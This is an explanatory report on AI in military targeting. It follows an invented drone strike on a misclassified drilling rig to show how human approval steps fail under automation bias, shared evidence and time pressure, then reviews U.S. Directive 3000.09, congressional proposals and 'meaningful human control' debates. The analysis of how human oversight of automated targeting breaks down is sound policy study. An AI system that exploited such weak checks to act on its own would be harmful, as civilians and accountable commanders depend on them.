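# Human-machine teaming in military AI: how policy defines human roles, and whether human oversight works

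## What do people and machines each do in an AI-assisted attack?

In human-machine teaming, people and automated systems each do part of a task and exchange information. Armed forces have long worked this way with autopilots and radar. The newer element is artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned from many examples to do things such as recognise a vehicle in a photograph or draft a plan. Militaries now use AI to find and rank targets, match weapons to them and guide the weapons in flight. The United States and other governments have policies under which people keep judgment over the use of force. The value of such a policy depends on which parts of an attack people still carry out and what they know when they do.

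Most of the work in an attack happens before anyone fires. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the official guidance for American airmen, defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. The process is a cycle of six phases: a commander sets objectives; staff develop and prioritise targets that serve those objectives; specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and fly the missions; and staff assess the results and use them in the next cycle. When a target turns up too late for the day's plan, staff use a shorter sequence within the cycle, commonly called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A new edition came out on 1 May 2026 with 50 revised definitions and added requirements on civilian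 harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The sequence above comes from the earlier edition.

### An invented strike, step by step

A brigade is fighting outside a small farming town. Rockets fired from trucks have killed some of its soldiers, and its commander wants to destroy the launchers before they fire again.

Two drones and a satellite film the valley while receivers on a hill pick up radio signals. Detection software goes through the video frame by frame and draws a box round every object that resembles a vehicle, about 600 an hour. A second program, the classifier, gives each box a label and a score. It labels one truck on a farm track "rocket launcher", with a score of 0.91. The truck is a well-drilling rig with its mast folded flat along the back.

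The score measures how closely the picture fits a category that the software has learned. It means that 91 in 100 such trucks are launchers only if someone has tested the software on similar trucks, in similar terrain and light, and found that proportion. Nobody looks at all 600 boxes. By this point, people have chosen where the drones would fly and how high a score would send a detection onward, but they have made no decision about this truck.

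In the Air Force's usage, fixing a target means positively identifying it as worth engaging and locating it precisely enough to hit. Software can do much of this too. It pulls up earlier images of the same spot, flags a radio transmission 300 metres away and computes coordinates. In the track step, it follows the truck as it moves. A ranking program puts the truck third on a list of 40, based on its label, its distance from friendly troops and the time since the last rocket attack.

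An analyst opens the third entry. Her screen shows a cropped still with a box on it, the label, the score, a map and the note about the radio. She can accept the entry, reject it or ask for another look. The Air Force treats positive identification as crucial to a valid target, and in this strike she makes that identification. If anyone notices that the supposed launch tube is a drilling mast, it will probably be her.

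She accepts, and the truck moves to the step that the Air Force also calls "target". Staff check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon. The machine can search the list by coordinates, count the people its detector has found nearby, compute a blast radius and propose an armed drone with enough fuel. A military lawyer advises on whether the truck is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain. The commander decides whether to strike or, as the Air Force advises, delegates that decision to the command post with the best information. This can be the longest of the six steps, though the whole sequence may have to fit into minutes. The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences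 but, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, it sets no explicit limits on where in the chain they may use AI.

The order then goes to the drone's operator, someone confirms once more that the target is hostile, and the operator launches a missile that steers itself to the truck. Afterwards a camera passes over the wreck, and software compares the images from before and after and correctly reports a destroyed vehicle. But the software is built to detect damage and can't determine whether the vehicle was a launcher. Unless a person goes back to check, the strike enters the records as a success and everyone trusts the classifier a little more, even though the rocket fire continues.

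### Approval without independent information

The analyst, the lawyer, the commander and the drone's operator each made a real decision and could have stopped this strike, but they all depended on what the software displayed. The ranking program showed the analyst only 40 of the objects. The lawyer's count of nearby civilians came from the same software that had detected the truck. The commander read a summary of what the analyst and the lawyer had seen.

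Suppose that the analyst, the lawyer and the commander each catch nine wrong labels in ten. If they work from separate evidence, one wrong label in a thousand gets past all three. If they all look at the same cropped still, they will tend to miss the same ones, and the share that gets through rises towards one in ten. A fourth reviewer looking at the same screen would hardly help, but a second camera angle might.

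An approval step also cannot catch targets that the detector misses. If the detector doesn't draw a box around a real launcher under netting at the edge of an orchard, the launcher never reaches the list for someone to accept or reject.

Commanders have always depended on what other people passed up to them, and a lieutenant can leave things out as easily as a program can. But a commander can ask the lieutenant why he dropped a report, and other officers won't necessarily repeat his mistakes, whereas a classifier that confuses drilling rigs with launchers may do so wherever the army runs it. Doctrine provides for a more independent check in the full targeting cycle, where analysts from the wider intelligence community vet the evidence behind a target before it goes on the list. Time pressure limits this check, and the U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a compressed decision cycle carries more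 risk because it leaves too little time for detailed coordination.

Something like this appears to be happening in practice. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who has written about the American military's Maven Smart System, told GZERO Media (2026) that AI is speeding up the find and fix steps. The military maintains that commanders always make the final decision, but Manson says the process behind those decisions now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

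### Software that recommends targets and weapons that select them

The software that found the truck is an AI decision-support system. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the term for algorithms that offer solutions a human expert may accept or reject. Such a system does not fire weapons. The missile is a separate machine with its own degree of autonomy, but public debate about "killer robots" often treats the two as one.

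For weapons, the usual definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the American directive on autonomy in weapon systems. They depend on who selects the target and very little on how sophisticated the technology is. The table applies them to the truck and adds the informal "loop" terms, which for the weapons follow the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

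| System | What the machine does | What the person does | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decision-support system | Labels the truck a launcher and lists it | Accepts or rejects the recommendation | In the loop, if a person must approve each strike |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Attacks the truck after an operator selects it | Selects that truck, or a specific group of trucks | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Finds, selects and attacks the truck | Watches, and can break off the attack | On the loop |
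| Autonomous weapon without supervision | Finds, selects and attacks the truck | Decides to activate the weapon in that place at that time | Out of the loop |

An attack with a person in the loop needs that person's approval, while an attack with a person on the loop goes ahead unless the person stops it. The difference matters a great deal when the person is too busy or confused to respond, or is out of radio contact, because the attack then goes ahead only if the person is on the loop.

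The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. The directive counts an operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon can search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, put selected targets in order and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which ones to engage. An operator who is "in the loop" may still be unable to intervene after launch, as with a "fire and forget" missile, which is semi-autonomous.

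The operator may also select a group of targets, but the Department of Defense requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class or model of vehicle. The operator could therefore select three launchers that the analyst watched form a column this morning. A weapon sent to attack "any rocket launcher in the valley" would be selecting its own targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a less clear case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is uncertain whether the operator's original selection still covers them.

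A weapon's class depends on how people operate it as well as on what it can do. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. Just Security therefore describes it as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users run as a semi-autonomous one. Those users could move it to another row of the table by changing their procedures, without changing the hardware. Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, can detect and destroy radar transmitters without human help. Russia's V2U, a drone deployed to Ukraine in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to choose and attack targets without an operator.

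The directive has no category for decision-support software. The Congressional Research Service says the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so its categories cover the missile that hit the drilling rig but not the program that misidentified the rig as a launcher. The definitions date from January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

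People increasingly apply the loop terms to the targeting process as a whole, where they are vaguer. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg finding that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the doctrine's phrase "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and reads it as a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". He may be right, but the Pentagon had not published the text when he wrote in September, and "actions" could mean anything from turning a camera towards a truck to firing at it.

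### Trusting the machine too much or too little

The brigade has good reason to rely on the software, which can examine 600 vehicles in an hour when the analyst cannot. Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its accuracy warrants. For example, the analyst over-relies on the classifier if she takes its 0.91 at face value for a kind of truck on which nobody has tested it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The analyst shows it when she reads the label and never opens the morning's video, in which the crew raises the mast and starts to drill. Complacency is monitoring an automated system too little because it has usually worked. She shows it when, after three good weeks, she stops spot-checking the detections that scored too low to make the list. Many writers use "automation bias" for both. *AI Safety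 and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), for example, uses the term for both reduced vigilance and misplaced trust.

They also distinguish two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error is acting on the system's wrong advice, which in this example destroys the drilling rig. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Here, no box appears for the launcher in the orchard, so nobody looks, and that night the launcher fires on the brigade.

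People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. Suppose a better classifier had labelled the truck a drilling rig, but the commander, with rockets landing every night, overruled it and fired. The outcome for the drilling crew would be the same. Kahn and colleagues point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms; they may just use the software sensibly.

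Using the system this way is called calibrated trust, which means trust that matches how reliable the system is in each situation. The analyst would rely on the classifier to identify launchers in open desert at noon, if it has a good record there, and go back to the raw video when the object is a lone truck on a farm track at dusk. To do so, she needs to know where the software is weak and have time to look at the video.

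Time may be the scarcer of the two. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate its results. A policy can require an analyst to approve every strike, but it is much harder to know whether she can find out that the supposed launcher is a drilling rig and then stop the missile.

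## What do United States rules require of the human?

The main American rule on the human role in weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole department and governs how the armed forces design, test, buy and use weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The current version replaced it in January 2023.

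The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, requires an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. A search in early December found no updated text, so the 2023 version is the latest known. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it. Congress may therefore hear of a change before the public does.

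The memorandum gives few clues about what the update will contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", where "controllable" means that someone can monitor and correct what a system does. It also tells the secretary to protect the chain of command. It mentions human oversight once, when it accuses America's competitors of neglecting it.

### Judgment without a human in the loop

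The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has been there since 2012, but neither version of the directive defines "appropriate".

American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A warship's defensive gun may have only a few seconds to stop an incoming missile, and if a sailor had to approve each shot, many would come too late. The crew exercises its judgment earlier, when it decides to switch the gun to automatic in waters where no friendly aircraft are flying. A drone searching a farming valley for rocket launchers has more time, so a rule could reasonably require more of the person who sends it, but a rule that strict would make the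 gun unusable.

"Judgment" is also a looser word than "control". According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard calls for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A person has to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The Service adds that the requirement does not mean that a human is in the loop.

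The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons sets out a procedure for approving them. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each engagement, or even a person who watches. Having a human in the loop may be common practice, or only something people hope for. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense when the 2023 version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

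Suppose the brigade outside the farming town replaced its analyst with an autonomous drone and sent it to destroy any rocket launcher in the valley between noon and three o'clock. The directive would allow this if senior officials had approved the weapon. The commander would exercise judgment by choosing the valley, the hours and the type of target, but nobody would check whether the drilling rig was a launcher. To spare the rig, the commander would have to know before launch that the drone's software confuses folded masts with launch tubes, and that people in this valley drill wells. This kind of judgment is a forecast of how a machine will behave around objects the commander has not seen. The forecast can be good only if someone has tested the machine on the kinds of objects it will encounter and told the commander the results.

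Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that this flexible standard has lacked a clear definition. So an engineer cannot look up how much human judgment is enough, and a critic will find it hard to show that a particular weapon allows too little.

This standard probably still applies, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum on AI "apparently removed" it. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy in late April, and Liang treated it as established in the summer. But the Pentagon's priorities have clearly changed. Liang reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy on 9 January requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that the order implied a reassessment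 of earlier restraints.

### Training, testing and the operator's controls

Most of the directive covers work done before a weapon reaches an operator. It requires only that the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, duties that apply equally to rifles and drones.

Commanders of American operations have a more specific duty to use each weapon in a way that fits its design, its testing, its operators' training and the terms of its approval. This duty limits the freedom, described earlier, to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one by changing procedures. If the users of Anduril's Altius drone wanted it to choose its own targets, the hardware would not need to change, but the commander would need approval for the new use unless one of the directive's exemptions applied.

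The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy is trying to fool it. Under this rule, the brigade's commander ought to learn about the drone's problem with drilling rigs.

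The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had nearly the same requirements, but didn't include showing who performs which actions.

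These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern the state of the machine. An operator could know that the seeker is working, that the drone has fuel and that the next step is hers, and still have no way to tell a launcher from a drilling rig. The interface rules don't require the screen to show the evidence for a target, how often the software is wrong about such targets, or what else the object might be. They also don't set a minimum time for the decision. A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can understand and audit, but those people might be engineers or investigators who look at the data after the strike.

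The directive is more demanding on testing. Testers must check the hardware and software, then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. They must look for unanticipated behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. After the weapon enters service, the owners must watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests. They must also show that they can quickly reprogram an AI system that behaves in unintended ways.

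In 2012 the department wrote that these measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, but in 2023 it changed this to providing "sufficient confidence". The newer wording more accurately reflects what testing can do, though it doesn't specify who decides what is sufficient. The department also openly accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and says this does not mean never firing. The same definition lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so the department does not assume that a person will catch every mistake.

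The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in October that officials said their AI weapons and projects did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition and ways to see through camouflage. The finding concerns AI guidelines in general, so it does not establish that anyone broke Directive 3000.09, but it makes it harder to assume that adequate tests took place just because a written rule required testing. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

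### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before entering service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before the weapon enters service.

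| Weapon | What it may attack | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | Targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | Not required |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attack | Equipment, such as incoming missiles | Not required |
| Operator-supervised weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Equipment | Not required |
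| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-physical force, such as some electronic jamming | Equipment | Not required |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Whatever the officials approve | Required twice |

In both versions of the directive, the exemption from senior review for defensive systems does not cover weapons that select people as targets. The 2012 text explicitly excluded human targets, and the 2023 text limits the exemption to weapons that target equipment. Neither version bans weapons that target people. A gun that automatically fired at people approaching a base would go to senior review, and the officials could approve it.

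Before development, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will stay within its intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they must verify that the weapon, its controls, the doctrine and the training have been shown to work together to allow people to exercise appropriate judgment. This demonstration is the closest the directive comes to testing whether people can do the job that policy gives them. But the directive sets no standard for passing it, and the review that includes it does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

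The review also starts fairly late, because formal development of a major programme begins at the Pentagon's "Milestone B", by which time engineers may have worked on the technology for years. "Fielding" means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its builders later change its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved.

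When there is an urgent military need, any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver would not affect the rules on human judgment, testing and training, which are in other parts of the directive. In 2012 the department said that a waiver could not remove the legal review, but in 2023 it dropped that exception. A separate provision still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy or modify. A waiver would therefore not exempt a weapon from the law, but the three officials might no longer have to see the lawyers' conclusions before the weapon went into service.

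The 2023 directive also dropped a rule about lost communications. The earlier version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft be unable to pick new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The effect of the 2023 text is similar, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets when it loses contact has an autonomous mode and therefore loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Under either version, designers who want this behaviour can ask senior officials to approve it.

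Otherwise the two versions are similar, although the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, by Breaking Defense's count. It gained a flow chart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise the reviewers. The Arms Control Association found the new version "remarkably similar" to its predecessor, and Horowitz said it was "not a major policy change".

Outsiders cannot easily find out what the reviewers have accepted. When a reporter asked about particular weapons in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss how the review applied to any of them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a description of how a weapon picks its targets would help an enemy deceive it. But a standard as open as "appropriate" gets its meaning from the cases officials decide under it. Because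 those cases are secret, the public knows very little about how much human judgment the standard requires in practice.

### The gap for targeting software

The 2023 directive does not cover targeting software, even though the software may influence who is killed more than the missile does. This is because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", a general category that was not in the 2012 list of exclusions.

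In the strike on the drilling rig, neither the semi-autonomous missile nor the classifier needs senior review. The directive's interface rules cover the drone operator's console but not the analyst's screen, where someone could have noticed the mistake. Its training rules cover the people who fire the missile but don't require anyone to teach the analyst what the classifier gets wrong. The missile and the classifier each comply with the rules, which don't require anyone to test them together.

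*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing the gap by changing the definition. It argues that autonomy is now found in the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when and what to strike, as well as in the drone or missile that delivers the force. CSIS would treat this software as a weapon system in its own right and extend the change to regulation, doctrine and training. The directive leaves room for this because it does not define "weapon system" and refers readers to the department's dictionary.

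The case looks strongest where approval has become a formality. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects its targets, however the operator chooses them. Both an analyst who studies the morning's video and one who accepts 40 entries in ten minutes have "selected" their targets. If operators nearly always accept the software's choice, the software and missile together behave much like an autonomous weapon but avoid the review required for one.

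There is also a good case for leaving such software to the ordinary rules of targeting, which already bind the analyst, the lawyer and the commander, whether their information came from a classifier, a satellite photograph or an informant. Software that recommends a target applies no force, and a person can still reject the recommendation. The wider definition would be hard to limit, since maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets also influence what an army attacks. The senior review suits a missile that changes every few years better than a program that changes every few weeks. If each substantial change to an algorithm needed six signatures, units might keep using an old version with known faults.

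The practical objections apply more to the senior review than to the rest of the directive. The Pentagon could require realistic tests of the analyst and the software together, training in the software's known weaknesses, and a screen that shows the underlying evidence, without sending every update to three senior officials. The ordinary rules don't clearly require any of these measures. They establish who is accountable for approving the target, but not whether that person could check it independently. They are also hard to rely on as the safeguard because they are changing, and the new doctrine that the Pentagon reportedly approved in April was still unpublished in September.

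Other guidance covers some of the same ground. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, apply to its AI in general. They call for staff to use appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for what AI does. They also call for testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The October audit is a reason not to rely on these principles too heavily. NSPM-11 also ordered a new policy, within the same 90 days, on governing AI in national security systems, and that policy could cover targeting software even if the revised directive does not.

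Some members of Congress want rules written for this purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a provision in the House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The provision lists target development, matching weapons to targets, and recommendations to engage. Those uses cover nearly every program in the drilling-rig strike. The provision would leave the content of the guidelines to the Pentagon.

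### Who decides on the human role?

Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does. It was one of four firms that had won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the Pentagon reportedly asked to use their models for "all lawful purposes". According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court issued a preliminary injunction in its favour in March, but the Congressional Research Service describes an appeals court's ruling of 8 April as undoing it. The Pentagon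 is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was more about who may set the limits than about an existing weapon. The directive lets the department approve autonomous weapons case by case, and a contract clause would have removed that choice for Anthropic's models. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon instead refers to existing policy on human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Unless a contract fixes that policy as it stood at signing, the Pentagon can loosen the limit by rewriting the policy. In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

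Congress could set a limit that neither a company nor the Pentagon could change alone, but so far it has mostly asked for information. It requires reports of changes to the directive, and a law for fiscal year 2025 also requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. The law for fiscal year 2026 added a section on notifying Congress of waivers. The summary in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, also describes new provisions on legal reviews for the annual report. These additions may partly make up for what the 2023 directive dropped, because members of Congress can ask what the lawyers concluded about a weapon fielded under a waiver. None of these laws sets a minimum role for people.

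The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed firmer rules on 10 June 2026, in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". This would require systems to allow human supervision, offer a way to intervene or stop, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, give controllers adequate data and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also write the senior review into law, set up a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

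The requirements for supervision and intervention would have more effect than the new phrase about responsibility. As Liang describes them, they come close to requiring a person on the loop, which the directive does not do. Compliance might be difficult for a weapon designed to search for targets out of radio contact, though much would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted "allow". The responsibility requirement is easier to satisfy, because a commander can be fully responsible for a strike that nobody examined. Holding him answerable afterwards does not give him the time or evidence he needs to decide well before the strike.

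The committee relied mainly on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but also took substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Reed-Coons bill (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) would require the Pentagon to classify both AI capabilities and autonomous weapons, with some exemptions, by the level of human judgment needed to limit the danger to its own staff and to civilians. If Congress adopted that wording, it could bring targeting software under the same standard as weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who is behind some of the defence bill's provisions, told NOTUS that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). NOTUS also notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, so the directive's wording could become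 law without being made any clearer.

Kelly's other proposal, with the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects the skills that troops need to keep. An analyst who has spent two years accepting or rejecting boxes drawn by AI may no longer be able to find a launcher in raw video, in which case going back to the video will not help her much.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, tells the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind and leaves it more discretion. The two chambers had to agree on one text, and the House Armed Services Committee released the final bill on 8 December, according to Smith (2026), *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*. The Senate committee's vote in June did not guarantee that its language would be in the final bill, which was not yet law when it was released. Until Congress enacts its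 own standard, the human role in American weapons depends on a directive that the secretary of defense can rewrite, and the president has told him to do so.

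## What do other governments and international bodies require?

Many governments want a firmer rule than the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". They usually demand "meaningful human control", which means that people must keep substantive control over the use of force, not just a formal role in it. No treaty contains the phrase yet, but it has shaped more than ten years of talks at the United Nations. Britain, China and other military powers have responded with their own formulas, which differ mainly in how early the last human decision may come.

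### How the phrase entered the UN talks

Article 36, a small British group that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British government policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. Later that year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. By their first meeting on the subject, in May 2014, many delegations were using the phrase.

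Article 36 started from the observation that almost everyone objects to a machine applying force with no human control at all. It also observed that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target, without knowing what is going on, does not really control the weapon. This second observation applies equally to the analyst who accepts 40 entries in ten minutes, although the campaign that followed concentrated on weapons.

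Accounts of meaningful human control vary but tend to share the same elements. If the brigade sent an autonomous drone to destroy any rocket launcher in the valley between noon and three o'clock, its commander would have to understand how it picks targets and limit what it may attack, for how long and where. The drone would have to behave predictably, so that test results from the range also hold over the valley. Someone would have to be able to call it off in time, and a particular person would have to answer for the result. The Red Cross had recommended similar limits, as well as limits on scale and on the situations in which forces use such weapons, according to a conference report by the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022).

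These elements can partly replace one another. If the drone will be out of radio contact, nobody can call it off, but the commander can limit it to one hillside for 20 minutes instead of a whole valley for three hours. Limits can't replace understanding the drone, however, because it could still attack the drilling rig while staying within its permitted area and time.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for human control over an autonomous system. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible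 for what it does.

The drone's commander has reason to destroy truck-mounted launchers, because they fire on his troops, and to spare civilians' trucks and any launcher whose crew is surrendering. The drone's software responds to something much simpler, perhaps a long tube on the back of a truck. In a desert where the only such trucks are enemy launchers with fighting crews, the drone does what the commander has reason to want. In the farming valley, the tube may be a drilling mast, so the drone fails the tracking condition there.

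Tracking therefore depends on the place as much as on the software, and a commander can improve tracking by sending the same drone somewhere simpler. Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee tracking, because if the operator approves every box on the screen, the drone and the operator together still respond only to tubes. On this account, people could have better control over a weapon with no live operator than over one whose operator approves targets out of habit.

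The tracing condition fails for a different reason. An engineer who tested the software may know that it mistakes masts for launch tubes, but has never heard of this valley. The commander knows that farmers there drill wells, but hasn't seen the test results. Together they know enough to prevent the strike, but neither does alone. The condition still fails even though the commander signed the order and accepts the blame. To meet it, the army would have to get the test results to him before launch.

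The two conditions explain control better than they measure it. They don't specify how many drilling rigs a drone may hit for every hundred launchers before it no longer counts as tracking anyone's reasons, or whose reasons count when the commander and the lawyer disagree. A government that wanted to write them into a regulation would have to add thresholds and tests.

### Is the phrase too vague or too strict?

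The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that "meaningful human control" had won wide support without any agreement on what it required. One government may take it to mean that a person approves every shot, and another that a person decides once to switch the weapon on. But the law of war often uses open-ended terms. For example, armies must judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive" without a numerical threshold. Crootof proposed treating existing law as the minimum that any reading of the phrase must meet. The American term "appropriate" is hardly more exact than "meaningful", so the vagueness of "meaningful" is a weak reason to prefer the American term.

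The United States made a better argument in a 2018 working paper for the UN talks: an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, if he reflexively approved whatever the weapon recommended. This is a good reason to require judgment in addition to control, but not instead of it, because a commander with good judgment can't act on a change of mind if the drone no longer accepts commands.

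Other critics think the phrase demands too much. Armies want autonomous weapons largely for situations in which nobody can steer them, because the enemy is jamming the radio or a missile is seconds away. Requiring a live link to a person would remove the main reason for building them. Without that requirement, "control" could refer to decisions that people made hours earlier, which is an odd use of the word.

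Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, suggests a different name in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). She bases her "advance control directive" on the medical advance directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. People would work out in advance what a weapon may do in a given situation. The weapon could then act too fast for anyone to follow, or for too long for anyone to stay attentive, and those who had authorised it would remain responsible.

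"Command" accurately describes what happens when a drone flies out of contact, but the drone has nobody on the scene to interpret its orders. A sergeant ordered to destroy the launchers in a valley would see farmers around a well and understand that the order didn't mean them. Similarly, someone interprets a patient's directive at the bedside, when the doctors know what is wrong. The people who write a drone's directive must instead anticipate what it could mistake for a launcher, such as a drilling rig. Advocates of meaningful human control can also reply that they don't necessarily ask for constant steering, since limits on time and area have long been part of the idea. The remaining dispute is whether some weapons are too unpredictable for any advance instructions to be adequate.

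### What individual governments require

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The ministry accepts either real-time supervision or control through operating limits that people set in advance. A British commander who chose the area, the hours and the type of target could therefore claim to have met the standard. "Involvement" is even looser than "judgment", because it covers people who take part without deciding anything.

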